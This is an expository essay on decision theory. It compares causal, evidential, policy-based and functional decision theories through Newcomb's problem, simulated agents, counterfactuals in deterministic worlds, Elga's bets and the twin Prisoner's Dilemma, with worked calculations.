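The values 1/4 and 1/3 come from an example by Cooper and colleagues, in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and follows the simulation's result. People disagree about the probability that the agent is the simulation, for the same reason they disagree about the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once, or twice with no memory of the first time. "Halfers" say the agent has learned nothing about the coin, so tails keeps its probability of 1/2 and the chance of being the simulation is half of that, or 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to the three possible choosers, only one of whom is simulated, so they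 put the chance at 1/3. In this example, CDT recommends one box on either view.

Some people don't meet even a low threshold. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something has a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Someone who is sure that a simulated brain would have no experiences can conclude that she is not simulated, because she has experiences. For her, s is 0, and Neal thinks she should treat the predictor like one who sorts people. But she has to be very sure for taking both boxes to make sense. If c is her probability that the simulation is conscious, s is c/2 for a halfer and c/(1 + c) for a thirder, so c must be below roughly 1/500 or 1/1000, respectively. Neal says it is hard to know whether a model could be too accurate to count as sorting and still not be conscious. If one could, CDT would recommend taking two boxes against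 it and FDT would recommend taking one.

The even odds also depend on how good the simulation is. If the simulated room had visible flaws, a simulated participant who noticed them would take one box, while the real participant, seeing none, would take both. The real participant would leave with $1,001,000, and the predictor would have been wrong. Neal leaves open whether a perfect simulation would be a second conscious being or the same one running in two places. If it were the same one, the prediction would not really come before the choice. He also sets aside the possibility that there is no real participant and no money, because it can't favour either choice when neither would pay anything.

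A selfish simulation is a more serious problem for the argument. The simulated participant will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses, and it will never receive any money. If it cares only about what happens to itself, the million on its side of the sum disappears:

CDT gain from one box = 1/2 × (−1,000) + 1/2 × 0 = −500

If the agent doesn't care what happens to her simulated near-copy, CDT again recommends taking two boxes, while EDT still recommends one for the usual reasons. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the agent and the copy have nearly identical thoughts and neither is ever sure that it isn't the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about a near-copy would seem to have no reason to care about her own future self.

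I don't find that last argument convincing. Tomorrow's self will grow out of today's and remember it, but the real participant will remember nothing of what the simulation went through. A perfect copy of a selfish person is also selfish and wants the money for itself. However, a little generosity is enough to favor one box. If a participant is equally likely to be simulated or real, taking one box is better as long as the simulated participant values a dollar for the real one at more than a tenth of a cent for itself. Neal noted in 2006 that an agent that meant to give the money to charity all along has the same goal whichever participant it is. Aaronson, replying to a commenter, stipulated that the simulated agent wants to maximise the real one's earnings. CDT therefore recommends one box to most actual people, but not to a perfectly selfish agent.

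### Three simulations and a coin

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three. Suppose that the real participant and all three simulated ones choose at random, each taking one box with probability p, and that their random choices are independent. The probability that at least two simulated participants take one box is

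q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant can expect

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p)

The expected payoff is highest where its derivative, 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000, falls to zero, at a p of about 0.99983. There it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than for an agent that always takes one box.

The same p also looks right to a participant in the middle of deliberating. It has a 1/4 chance of being real, and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So

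CDT gain from one box = −1/4 × 1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

At p = 0.99983 this is zero, and the participant will not regret either choice the coin gives it. But if the others were certain to take one box, its vote could never change the majority, so it would prefer to take both boxes.

Neal argues that the eight-cent profit refutes the idea that all the copies are one person who must make a single choice. The profit comes from the rare occasions when the real participant takes both boxes while most of the simulated ones take one, which could not happen if all four had to act alike. This counts against treating the copies as a single agent choosing an act, but not against treating them as a single agent choosing a probability, because Neal finds the best p by assuming that all four use the same one. A theorist who thinks the copies share a decision procedure could recommend the same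 p.

The formula also gives −250 at p = 0, a less welcome consequence that Neal doesn't discuss. A participant who expects the others to take both boxes can't change the majority alone, so CDT recommends taking both as well, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. CDT recommended one box when there was only one simulation, whatever the other participant did, but with three simulations it can lead to either a very good policy or a very bad one, depending on what the agent expects of its copies.

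### Causal treatments without a literal simulation

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT could reach the same answers when the predictor simulates nobody. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. It could then reason as if the predictor were running simulations and it might be one of them. In one example, Dorothea has a twin, Theodora, whose choices depend on hers. Theodora will face the same choice twice, with her memory erased in between. Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of herself. Theodora follows the majority of the three with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

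They prove that, for a wide class of problems, CDT allows the policy an agent would have chosen in advance, taking the predictor's response into account, as long as the agent has suitable beliefs about whether it is being simulated. The predictor's response must vary without jumps as the agent changes the probability of each act, which rules out a predictor who fills the box only for agents certain to take one box. They call the simulation approach causalist, "or perhaps pseudo-causalist", and the hesitation is justified. Suppose a predictor with 75% accuracy is sorting people by birthplace. Neal would say that the agent has no chance of being simulated, while an agent that followed their suggestion might put the chance at 1/4 or 1/3. Someone who knows how the sorting works has no obvious reason to believe the higher figures. Their approach is still causal in that the agent influences either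 the prediction or the real act, depending on whether it is the simulated agent or the real one. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if it were setting both at once.

Barnett's proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, changes what the agent evaluates but not its beliefs about where it is. In its causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy, roughly the kind of agent it is, affects both the act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. The act does not affect the prediction. An ordinary CDT agent imagines changing the act, which would not change the contents of the box. Barnett's agent imagines changing the policy, which would change both the act and the contents, so it takes one box. It also smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion is a cause of the policy and changing the policy would not change the lesion.

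Joyce could accept every arrow in the diagram and still take both boxes. By the time the agent chooses, its earlier policy has already influenced the prediction, and choosing differently now will not change what that policy was. Barnett agrees that the act does not cause the prediction, but holds that the relevant influence comes from having been the kind of agent that takes that act. Barnett's agent does not adjust its choice to what it observes at certain times, so it would leave the $1,000 behind even if both boxes were transparent and it could see the million. Barnett argues that this drawback becomes a virtue when an agent needs other people to rely on its assurances.

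Barnett's diagram also doesn't fit every predictor that the thesis allows. The thesis quotes a version of the problem in which the predictor may rely on a gene that determines the agent's choice. Like the lesion, the gene causes the policy, so imagining a different policy should change neither the gene nor the forecast. By the reasoning Barnett applies to smoking, an agent facing that predictor should take both boxes.

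## Causal and counterfactual dependence on a choice

Barnett's agent asks what would happen if it had a different policy, while an ordinary CDT agent asks what would happen if it acted differently. In both cases, the answer depends on what the agent holds fixed when it imagines the change. Philosophers call sentences like "if I took one box, I would get nothing" counterfactuals, and most versions of CDT use them to work out what an act is worth. Two agents can apply the same formula to Newcomb's problem and choose differently if they disagree about whether the forecast would have changed with the act.

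### Two formulas and when they agree

The oldest version of CDT is Stalnaker's, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978. Written out, its formula is

Value of A = Σ P(if the agent did A, O would result) × V(O)

where O runs over the possible outcomes and V(O) is how much the agent values each one. The formula works only if there is a fact about what would result from each act. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent bought one. Then "the agent would lose $99" and "the agent would lose $100" are both untrue. Each gets a probability of zero, so the formula gives the ticket a value of $0 and allows the agent to buy it.

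Lewis's formula avoids this. The states in it can be *dependency hypotheses*, written K:

Value of A = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what it does. A K can specify chances instead of definite results. For the ticket, the coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads under K, so the ticket's value is −$99.50.

The two formulas give the same values if every act has a definite outcome, each outcome settles everything the agent cares about, and each outcome consists of an act and a state of the world. The usual Newcomb problem meets these conditions, so the formulas agree there.

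### Causing an outcome and making a difference to it

In 2023, the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that counterfactual decision theory differs from CDT and is better. According to Gallow, Hedden gave three kinds of example: outcomes that would have happened anyway, acts the agent values for their own sake, and bets in a deterministic world.

In the first example, the agent wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Somebody else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If the agent throws too, its rock will knock the other one away and break the window instead. Throwing would cause the window to break, but the window will break in any case, so the effort of throwing is wasted. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT recommends not throwing, but he objects that this doesn't fit the idea behind the theory, that agents should do what is likely to cause good results.

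Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. One holds between particular events, as when a throw causes a window to break. The other is influence, as when *whether* someone throws affects *whether* the window breaks. The first matters for blame and the second for control. Gallow argues that CDT was always about control, even if its founders sometimes wrote carelessly about effects.

The distinction also applies to effects through a simulation. Suppose a simulated agent takes one box, which leads the predictor to put in the million, but if the agent had taken both, a careless assistant would have put the million in anyway. The simulated agent caused the million to be there, but that gave it no reason to take one box.

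Hedden's second example is about an agent with an hour to spare before dinner. It would enjoy a walk, and it also hopes for cake and not jello, but dinner is already made. A walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT ignores the pleasure of walking. Gallow answers that Lewis's formula values the act and the state together. Let a walk and cake each be worth 2, and let cake and jello be equally likely:

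Walk: 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3

Stay at home: 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1

CDT therefore recommends the walk. The same rule lets a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem care about the choice itself, for example if it dislikes looking greedy.

Gallow also makes a historical argument, that Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms preferred to speak of factors outside the agent's influence, but he accepted a counterfactual version too. They kept the name "causal" partly to leave room for people who analyse influence in some other way. Gallow finds that Hedden and Lewis really differ only on whether there can be definite chances where there are no definite outcomes. Joyce had already doubted that there can be, asking what the chance is that a child someone never had would have become a dentist. This doubt seems reasonable, but it doesn't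 apply to a box that is either full or empty.

### What stays the same when the choice changes

A person stands on a roof with no safety net below. A friend says, "If you jumped, you would die." The person replies, "I don't have a death wish, so if I jumped, there would be a net." Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* borrows this example from Frank Jackson and argues that both can be right. The friend holds the absence of a net fixed, while the person holds their good sense fixed. The reply is a *backtracking* counterfactual, because it supposes a change now and infers a change earlier.

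An agent that took both boxes, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000 can look back in the same two ways:

| How the agent imagines taking one box | Forecast | Money |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the past as it was | Both boxes | $0 |
| It lets the forecast match the new choice | One box | $1,000,000 |

Causal theorists use the first row, so they take both boxes. But with the second row, Stalnaker's formula gives $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, the same figures EDT gives for a perfect predictor.

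Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's own theory implies the second row. Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of a choice if it would hold after one act exactly when it would hold after the other, and they say the million passes this test because it is already in the box or not. Dorst thinks the natural explanation for the predictor's reliability is that it gets the agent's choice right in nearly all the possible situations close to the real one. If it is right in all of them, the agent would have found the million after taking one box but not after taking both. The million then fails the test, although nobody thinks the choice puts it there.

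Dorst also gives an example without a predictor. If he goes to the zoo today, for the only time in his life, then it was true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo. If he stays at home, it wasn't true. That fact about last year depends counterfactually on today's choice, but today's choice didn't cause anything last year. Dorst concludes that causal theorists must either accept a theory much closer to EDT or stop defining causal dependence by counterfactuals.

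The zoo example is convincing, but the argument about the predictor is less so, and Dorst admits that it rests mostly on intuition. Neal's predictor who sorts people by church membership and bowling scores is reliable too. If a typical two-boxer had changed his mind at the last moment, the church lists would have been the same and the forecast would have been wrong. So a good record doesn't show that the forecast would have been different if the person had changed his mind.

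Gallow deals with the zoo problem by using only *causal counterfactuals*, which by definition hold fixed everything the act does not influence. This guarantees that CDT recommends taking both boxes, but it won't persuade a one-boxer. She can agree that the forecast stays the same in a causal counterfactual and still ask why an agent should use causal counterfactuals to choose.

### A different choice in a deterministic world

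Keeping the past fixed is harder if the world is deterministic. The initial state of the universe and the laws of nature then together determine everything that happens later, including how many boxes the agent takes. An agent that took both boxes could have taken one only if the initial state had been different or the actual laws had not held throughout.

Lewis held that if the agent had chosen differently, a small "miracle", a local breach of the actual laws of nature, would have occurred shortly before the choice. Nearly everything earlier would have been the same, including the forecast, so the agent does better by taking two boxes. Cian Dorr instead holds that the laws would have been the same and the initial state slightly different.

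Dorr's view involves backtracking to the beginning of the universe, but that alone doesn't give the agent a reason to take one box. Gallow describes theorists of this kind as keeping the large-scale features of the distant past and changing only microscopic details, which have no visible effect until the moment of choice. A million dollars in a box is a large-scale feature, so these changes would leave it as it is. Gallow notes that even if somebody had measured the early universe, some microscopic change would probably leave the measurements the same and still alter the choice. The agent has a reason to take one box only if they suppose that the forecast would have been different too.

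Hedden's third example is a bet on determinism. Let Q be the statement that the initial state and the laws together entail that the agent takes bet A. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| Bet B | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

Bet B is $9 better in each column, and the agent seems to control neither the initial state nor the laws, so Hedden thinks CDT must recommend B. But anyone who takes B loses $1, and anyone who takes A almost certainly wins $1.

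Gallow points out that nobody can take B while Q is true, so the $10 prize is impossible and B doesn't dominate A. Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act, which rules out Q. Gallow also holds that an agent can have some control over a combination of two things without controlling either one. Suppose an experimenter sends two photons at a filter and can choose only whether their polarisations will match. Each photon has a 50% chance of getting through either way, but the chance that both get through is 41% if their polarisations match and 9% if they are opposite.

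The advice then depends on the counterfactuals. If the microscopic past would have differed, A would win $1 and B would lose $1, so CDT recommends A. With Lewis's miracles, an agent that in fact takes B would have lost $10 by taking A, because its choice would have broken the deterministic pattern. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take A:

Bet A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

Bet B: −1

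A is better only if p is above 9/11. An agent that expects to take A should therefore take A, and one that expects to take B should take B. This is odd advice, but Gallow notes that Hedden's theory also implies it if it uses the same counterfactuals. The example may be a reason to doubt Lewis's miracles, but it doesn't distinguish counterfactual decision theory from CDT.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, building on work by Arif Ahmed, found a pair of bets that is harder for causal theorists to answer. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out his argument and replies to it. The agent can raise its hand or keep it down. D is a deterministic theory of physics that the agent is confident is true. H says that the universe began in one of the states from which, according to D, the agent raises its hand. With sample prizes, the bets are:

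| | First bet: D true | First bet: D false | Second bet: H true | Second bet: H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep hand down | $0 | $100 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the first bet, raising the hand seems right, because that is a bet on the physics the agent believes. The second bet is a Newcomb problem in which the early universe takes the place of the forecast. Keeping the hand down pays $1,000 more whether H is true or false, so a causal theorist will keep it down.

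Elga proved that no single set of probabilities supports both choices. Write P_R for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its hand, and P_K for those on the supposition that it keeps it down. Raising the hand in the first bet requires P_R(D) to be greater than P_K(not D). Keeping it down in the second, however large the million is compared with the thousand, requires P_R(H) to be no greater than P_K(H). But if the agent raises its hand and D is true, H must be true. If it keeps its hand down and H is true, D must be false. So

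P_R(H) ≥ P_R(D) > P_K(not D) ≥ P_K(H)

which contradicts the second requirement. If D is 90% likely on either supposition, for example, raising the hand in the second bet is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000. To avoid this result, the agent has to keep its probability for H the same whatever it does, and then it can no longer prefer to bet on its own physics in the first bet.

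Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT, because an agent's probabilities can change while it deliberates. As the agent leans towards an act, it becomes more confident that it will perform that act, and so more confident that a good predictor forecast the act. In Gibbard and Harper's story *Death in Damascus*, a traveller knows that Death's appointment book almost certainly lists the city she will go to, Damascus or Aleppo. The more she leans towards Aleppo, the surer she is that the book lists Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks.

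Fusco gives a more pleasant example. An agent lives in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that it would go. The agent starts out 75% confident that it will stay, so it expects $7.50 from staying and $3.75 from going. Under Skyrms's rules for deliberation, the agent grows steadily more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better, until it is certain that it will stay.

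Now suppose the same agent, with the same starting probabilities, faces a different predictor, who has put $20 in its bank account if she forecast that it would stay. Another $5 is waiting in Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever the forecast, so this time the agent ends up certain to go. Fusco argues that Elga's bets work in the same way. The agent starts both bets with the same probabilities, but the different prizes lead it to different probabilities by the time it acts. Elga's proof applies only to agents that act on the same probabilities in both bets.

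If the agent faces both bets at once, its total payoff is the sum of the two. Given the prizes above, keeping the hand down is still better in every case, because the extra $1,000 is more than the $100 the agent could win by betting on D. If the first prize were $2,000, keeping the hand down would no longer dominate, and CDT would have no prior commitment to either act.

Fusco answers the proof but doesn't fully recover Elga's original intuition. She prefers a more permissive theory than Skyrms's, under which an agent may choose any act that would still look at least as good as the others once the agent was nearly sure to choose it. The Hoboken agent may then go to Secaucus for the $15. In Elga's first bet, Fusco argues that the agent *may* come to favour raising its hand, whereas Elga thought that raising it was the right choice. Joyce's response, as Fusco reports it, is more drastic. If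 D is true, one of the two acts is impossible and the agent has no real decision to make, so it should consider only the cases where D is false, even if it is 99% sure that D is true.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow thinks the trouble comes from the counterfactuals. Each of these claims about an agent in a deterministic world sounds true:

- If it had chosen differently, the laws would still have held.
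- If it had chosen differently, the initial state would have been the same.
- If it had chosen differently, something else would have been different.

They conflict only if one also assumes that if two things would each have been true, everything that follows from them together would have been true. Standard theories of counterfactuals make this assumption, but Gallow gives it up.

Gallow's replacement uses causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how some of them determine others. To find what would have happened had the agent acted differently, one changes the variable for the act, holds fixed every variable it doesn't influence, and works out the rest. Gallow applies this to a bet adapted from Ahmed, in which the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

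| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Under Lewis's counterfactuals, an agent that takes *a* and wins $10 would have won $11 by taking *b*, because a miracle would have happened. An agent that takes *b* and wins $1 would have won nothing by taking *a*. CDT therefore recommends *b* in both cases, although everyone who takes *a* wins $10 and everyone who takes *b* wins $1. In Gallow's model, the act does not influence whether a miracle happens. Switching from *a* to *b* keeps the agent in the "no miracle" column and lowers the prize from $10 to $1, so CDT recommends *a*. A similar model gives the same answer for a bet on the initial state.

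The method works because the variables in a model must be able to take any combination of values. The act, the full initial state and the deterministic laws can't all vary freely, so no single model can contain all three. The agent uses one model for a bet on the laws and another for a bet on the past. Elga's proof doesn't apply to this approach, because it assumes that the agent's suppositions about D and H fit into one set of probabilities, which they don't here. Giving up that assumption is a serious drawback, but it lets a causal theorist bet sensibly on physics and still take both boxes. In a model of Newcomb's problem, the act has no influence on the forecast, so the forecast is the same whichever act the agent chooses.

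### Changing the decision theory instead of the act

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also uses structural equations, but his model of Newcomb's problem has a variable for the decision theory the agent follows. That theory influences the act, and it may also influence the forecast, for example if the predictor can read it from the agent's eye movements or brain activity. The act itself has no influence on the forecast. The agent's payoff is

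Money = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

where A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts both. Otherwise they are 0.

Sjölander complains that people call one theory better than another without saying how they measure it. His own measure is the average payoff if a policy-maker could make everybody follow a given theory, perhaps through education. He assumes that agents understand their situation correctly and that theories leading to the same act get the same forecasts. Let Δ be how much more likely a forecast of both boxes is if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, then

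Average gain from EDT over CDT = 1,000,000Δ − 1,000

EDT does better than CDT if Δ is above 0.001 and worse if it is below. At a Δ of 0.8, EDT agents are $799,000 richer on average than CDT agents.

Δ can be zero even when a predictor is accurate. A predictor who sorts people by birthplace can be accurate enough for an EDT agent to take one box. But if everyone in the town learned EDT at school, their birthplaces would not change, and neither would the forecasts. Δ would be zero, and each of them would leave with $1,000 less than if they had learned CDT. The policy-maker needs to know whether the lessons would change the forecast, and can't learn this from the predictor's past record.

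None of this makes taking one box the better act once the agent is in front of the boxes. An agent following Sjölander's "personal decision theory", which maximises the agent's own counterfactual payoff instead of the population's average, also takes both boxes. So in the same model, teaching people a theory that leads them to take one box can be the better policy, even though each of them would get $1,000 more by taking both. The policy-maker gains because the decision theory affects the forecast by a path that doesn't pass through the act. If the output is a physical act, this gain is a side effect of the agent's decision procedure.

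## Functional dependence: the choice and the prediction as one computation

Sjölander's policy-maker can change the forecast by changing the theory people follow, but someone already facing the boxes can't change it by choosing one. FDT gives that person a choice closer to the policy-maker's, because the agent evaluates the output of its decision function rather than a physical act.

### Two calculators and one sum

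Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe add 6288 and 1048, both display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who sees one can be fairly sure of the other. Even a calculator with no shared history, built by aliens at the far end of the universe, would display 7336, because the sum has only one answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence*, and "functional dependence" is a plainer name for it.

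Functional dependence includes ordinary causation as a special case. If a calculator in Paris had displayed a different number, a scribe copying down its display would have written something different. Coincidence is not functional dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the one in Paris been green.

A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. Mistakes in the model weaken the link without removing it, just as a hardware fault may occasionally spoil one of the displays. In the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for Newcomb's problem, the decision function therefore leads to both the act and the prediction:

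```
                      +--> act -----------------------+
decision function ----|                               |--> money
                      +--> prediction --> opaque box -+
```

The prediction also depends on a chance factor, so it matches the function's output 99% of the time. The graph has the same shape as Barnett's, with a function in place of the policy. CDT and FDT differ over which variable the agent should imagine changing.

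To imagine a change, both theories use the *do* operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As in Gallow's causal models, it gives one variable a new value and recalculates only what that variable influences. A CDT agent applies it to the act, which leaves the contents of the box as they were. An FDT agent applies it to the decision function, which changes the act and the prediction alike. The two rules are

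CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is an expected value, V is how much the agent values the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its probabilities and G is its graph. FDT(P, G, x) is the variable for what the theory returns given P, G and x. The second rule refers to itself, because the agent's calculation contains a variable for its own result. This is harmless, since the agent can have a variable for the result without knowing its value, and programmers have long known how to write programs that contain their own descriptions.

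The rules also use the observation x differently. A CDT agent updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to determine which variable it sets. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses.

### What FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. An FDT agent therefore values the two outputs at $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box. EDT assigns the same values, but does so by counting every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says that, of the correlations CDT ignores, FDT counts only those that would be different if the agent's algorithm had a different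 output.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck. EDT therefore values the $100 at about −$900 and recommends the $1. An FDT agent sets its output to "$100" and leaves the chance of a cosmic ray unchanged, so it takes the $100, as does a CDT agent.

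An FDT agent doesn't change its mind about Newcomb's boxes at the last moment, even though it knows that it will take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that to consider taking both, the agent must suppose that its decision function returned "both boxes", in which case the million probably isn't there. The agent therefore values the output "both boxes" at only $11,000, without believing that it sends a signal into the past.

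Causal theorists will object to this step because the agent would get $1,000 more if it switched to taking both boxes and their contents stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what would happen if a working calculator displayed 3159 while 6288 + 1048 was still 7336. They hold that the dominance argument only restates CDT's way of imagining alternatives. If the forecast instead changes with the agent's output, switching to both boxes makes the agent worse off.

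Each side can thus claim that its choice dominates under its own counterfactuals, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how well the agents who follow them do. Schwarz says this measure is the main intuition behind their paper, and he rejects it. His textbook compares rich one-boxers to business-class passengers.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin

Functional dependence is easier to see without a predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the amounts Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent's own winnings are:

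| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The other player is the agent's perfect psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

A CDT agent that assigns probability p to its twin cooperating expects $1,000,000p from cooperating and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from defecting. It therefore defects, as does its twin, and each receives $1,000. An FDT agent compares only the two outcomes in which the twins make the same choice, because their shared function gives both the same output. Each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so both cooperate.

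David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The two remain alike even if the twin's machinery is unreliable. If the twin's act matches the shared output with probability r and is otherwise the opposite, FDT's calculation is the same as EDT's for Newcomb's problem, with r in place of R, so FDT recommends cooperating if r is above 0.5005.

The argument that the agent might be a simulation gives a selfish CDT agent no reason to cooperate here, because both twins are real and each plays for its own money. Cooperating causes the twin to receive $1,000,000 more and costs the agent $1,000, so a CDT agent that cared about its twin as much as about itself would cooperate. An FDT agent cooperates even if it doesn't care about its twin at all.

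### Why the forecast is not a side effect

Garrabrant's *Functional Side Effects* treats what a procedure returns inside a simulation as a direct result of its output. Functional decision theory (FDT) applies the same principle to everything that computes the function, including a predictor's calculations on scratch paper, so the million dollars in Newcomb's problem isn't a side effect of the decision procedure.

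FDT can therefore include effects that run through a predictor's model and still be an input-output account. It covers more of the places where an output has consequences, but it does not cover how a procedure reaches that output.

Suppose that two agents return the same output on every input. The first does FDT's sums and nothing else. The second begins by simulating an unhappy man for an hour, in such detail that he may be conscious, to see how he would approach the boxes. It then ignores him and does the same sums. A predictor who cares only about the choice fills the box for both agents. If the simulated hour is as bad as losing D dollars, the second agent's comparison is

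One box: 990,000 − D

Both boxes: 11,000 − D

The difference is $979,000 whatever D is. The agent may care very much about the simulated man, and the value V in its formula can include him. But under FDT, it compares this way of deciding with a kinder one only if an earlier decision has "simulate the man" and "just do the sums" among its possible outputs.

### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent the disagreement with two layers of variables. The lower layer contains events, such as the decision, the prediction and the payoff. Each event also has a *mechanism* in the upper layer, which determines how probable its values are, given the events that lead to it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. For Newcomb's problem, the arrows are:

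```
decision rule --> decision ---------------------------> money
decision rule --> prediction mechanism --> prediction --> money
```

EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. CDT sets the decision and cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the prediction stays the same. FDT sets the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction.

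A decision rule here specifies only the probability of each output given each input. The agent that simulates the unhappy man and the agent that only does the sums have the same rule, so the graph, like Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, doesn't distinguish between them. MacDermott and colleagues also simplify FDT slightly by having the agent choose the whole rule, whereas in the formula it chooses the output for the current input. The two are equivalent when there is only one possible input.

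Setting the rule is not enough to get all of FDT's recommendations. MacDermott and colleagues compare FDT with *updateless CDT*, which also chooses a rule but uses an ordinary physical graph. An updateless agent compares rules without first revising its probabilities on what it observes. Updateless CDT is close to Barnett's policy-based version of CDT.

| Theory | What the agent does to the graph | Newcomb's problem | Exact twin |
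|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the decision | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

The last column depends on what it means to change a rule. In this version of the twin problem, the players are programs with identical source code, and each player's computer turns the code into a decision rule. Tampering with the result on one computer would not change the rule on the other. A physical graph therefore has arrows from the source code to each player's rule but none between the rules, and an agent that sets its own rule does not change its twin's. An FDT agent instead supposes that the code gives a different rule wherever it is run. Its graph has an arrow from its own rule to its twin's, so the agent cooperates.

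That arrow is hard to justify by experiment. To learn what EDT needs to know, one can watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, one can assign acts to such agents at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, one can assign rules at random. But nobody can run a trial in which a given piece of code gives a different result everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because no one can yet explain how its followers could learn what they need to know, even in principle.

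They suggest that an updateless version of EDT could probably replace FDT. It needs only the observed correlations between rules and outcomes, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

The graph is hard to learn because it is hard to say what its arrows mean. Given an FDT agent's beliefs in Newcomb's problem, it follows mathematically that the agent takes one box. To evaluate taking both, the agent has to suppose that its function returned "both boxes", which is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. They usually assess a conditional by looking at possible situations close to the actual one in which the "if" clause is true, but there is no possible situation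 in which the function returned "both boxes". Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because anything follows from a contradiction. The supposition would support "the box is full" just as well as "the box is empty".

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the forecast to match the act, the agent would also have to suppose that the predictor's model of the actual function gave the other function's answer, which is again impossible.

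The first reply to the objection is that mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This is a fair comparison for an agent that hasn't finished deliberating, since it doesn't yet know what its function returns. It is less convincing for an agent that is already nearly certain to take one box. A mathematician who has proved a theorem can still assume its negation in a proof by contradiction, but this agent has to use an assumption it considers almost certainly false to estimate how much money is in a box.

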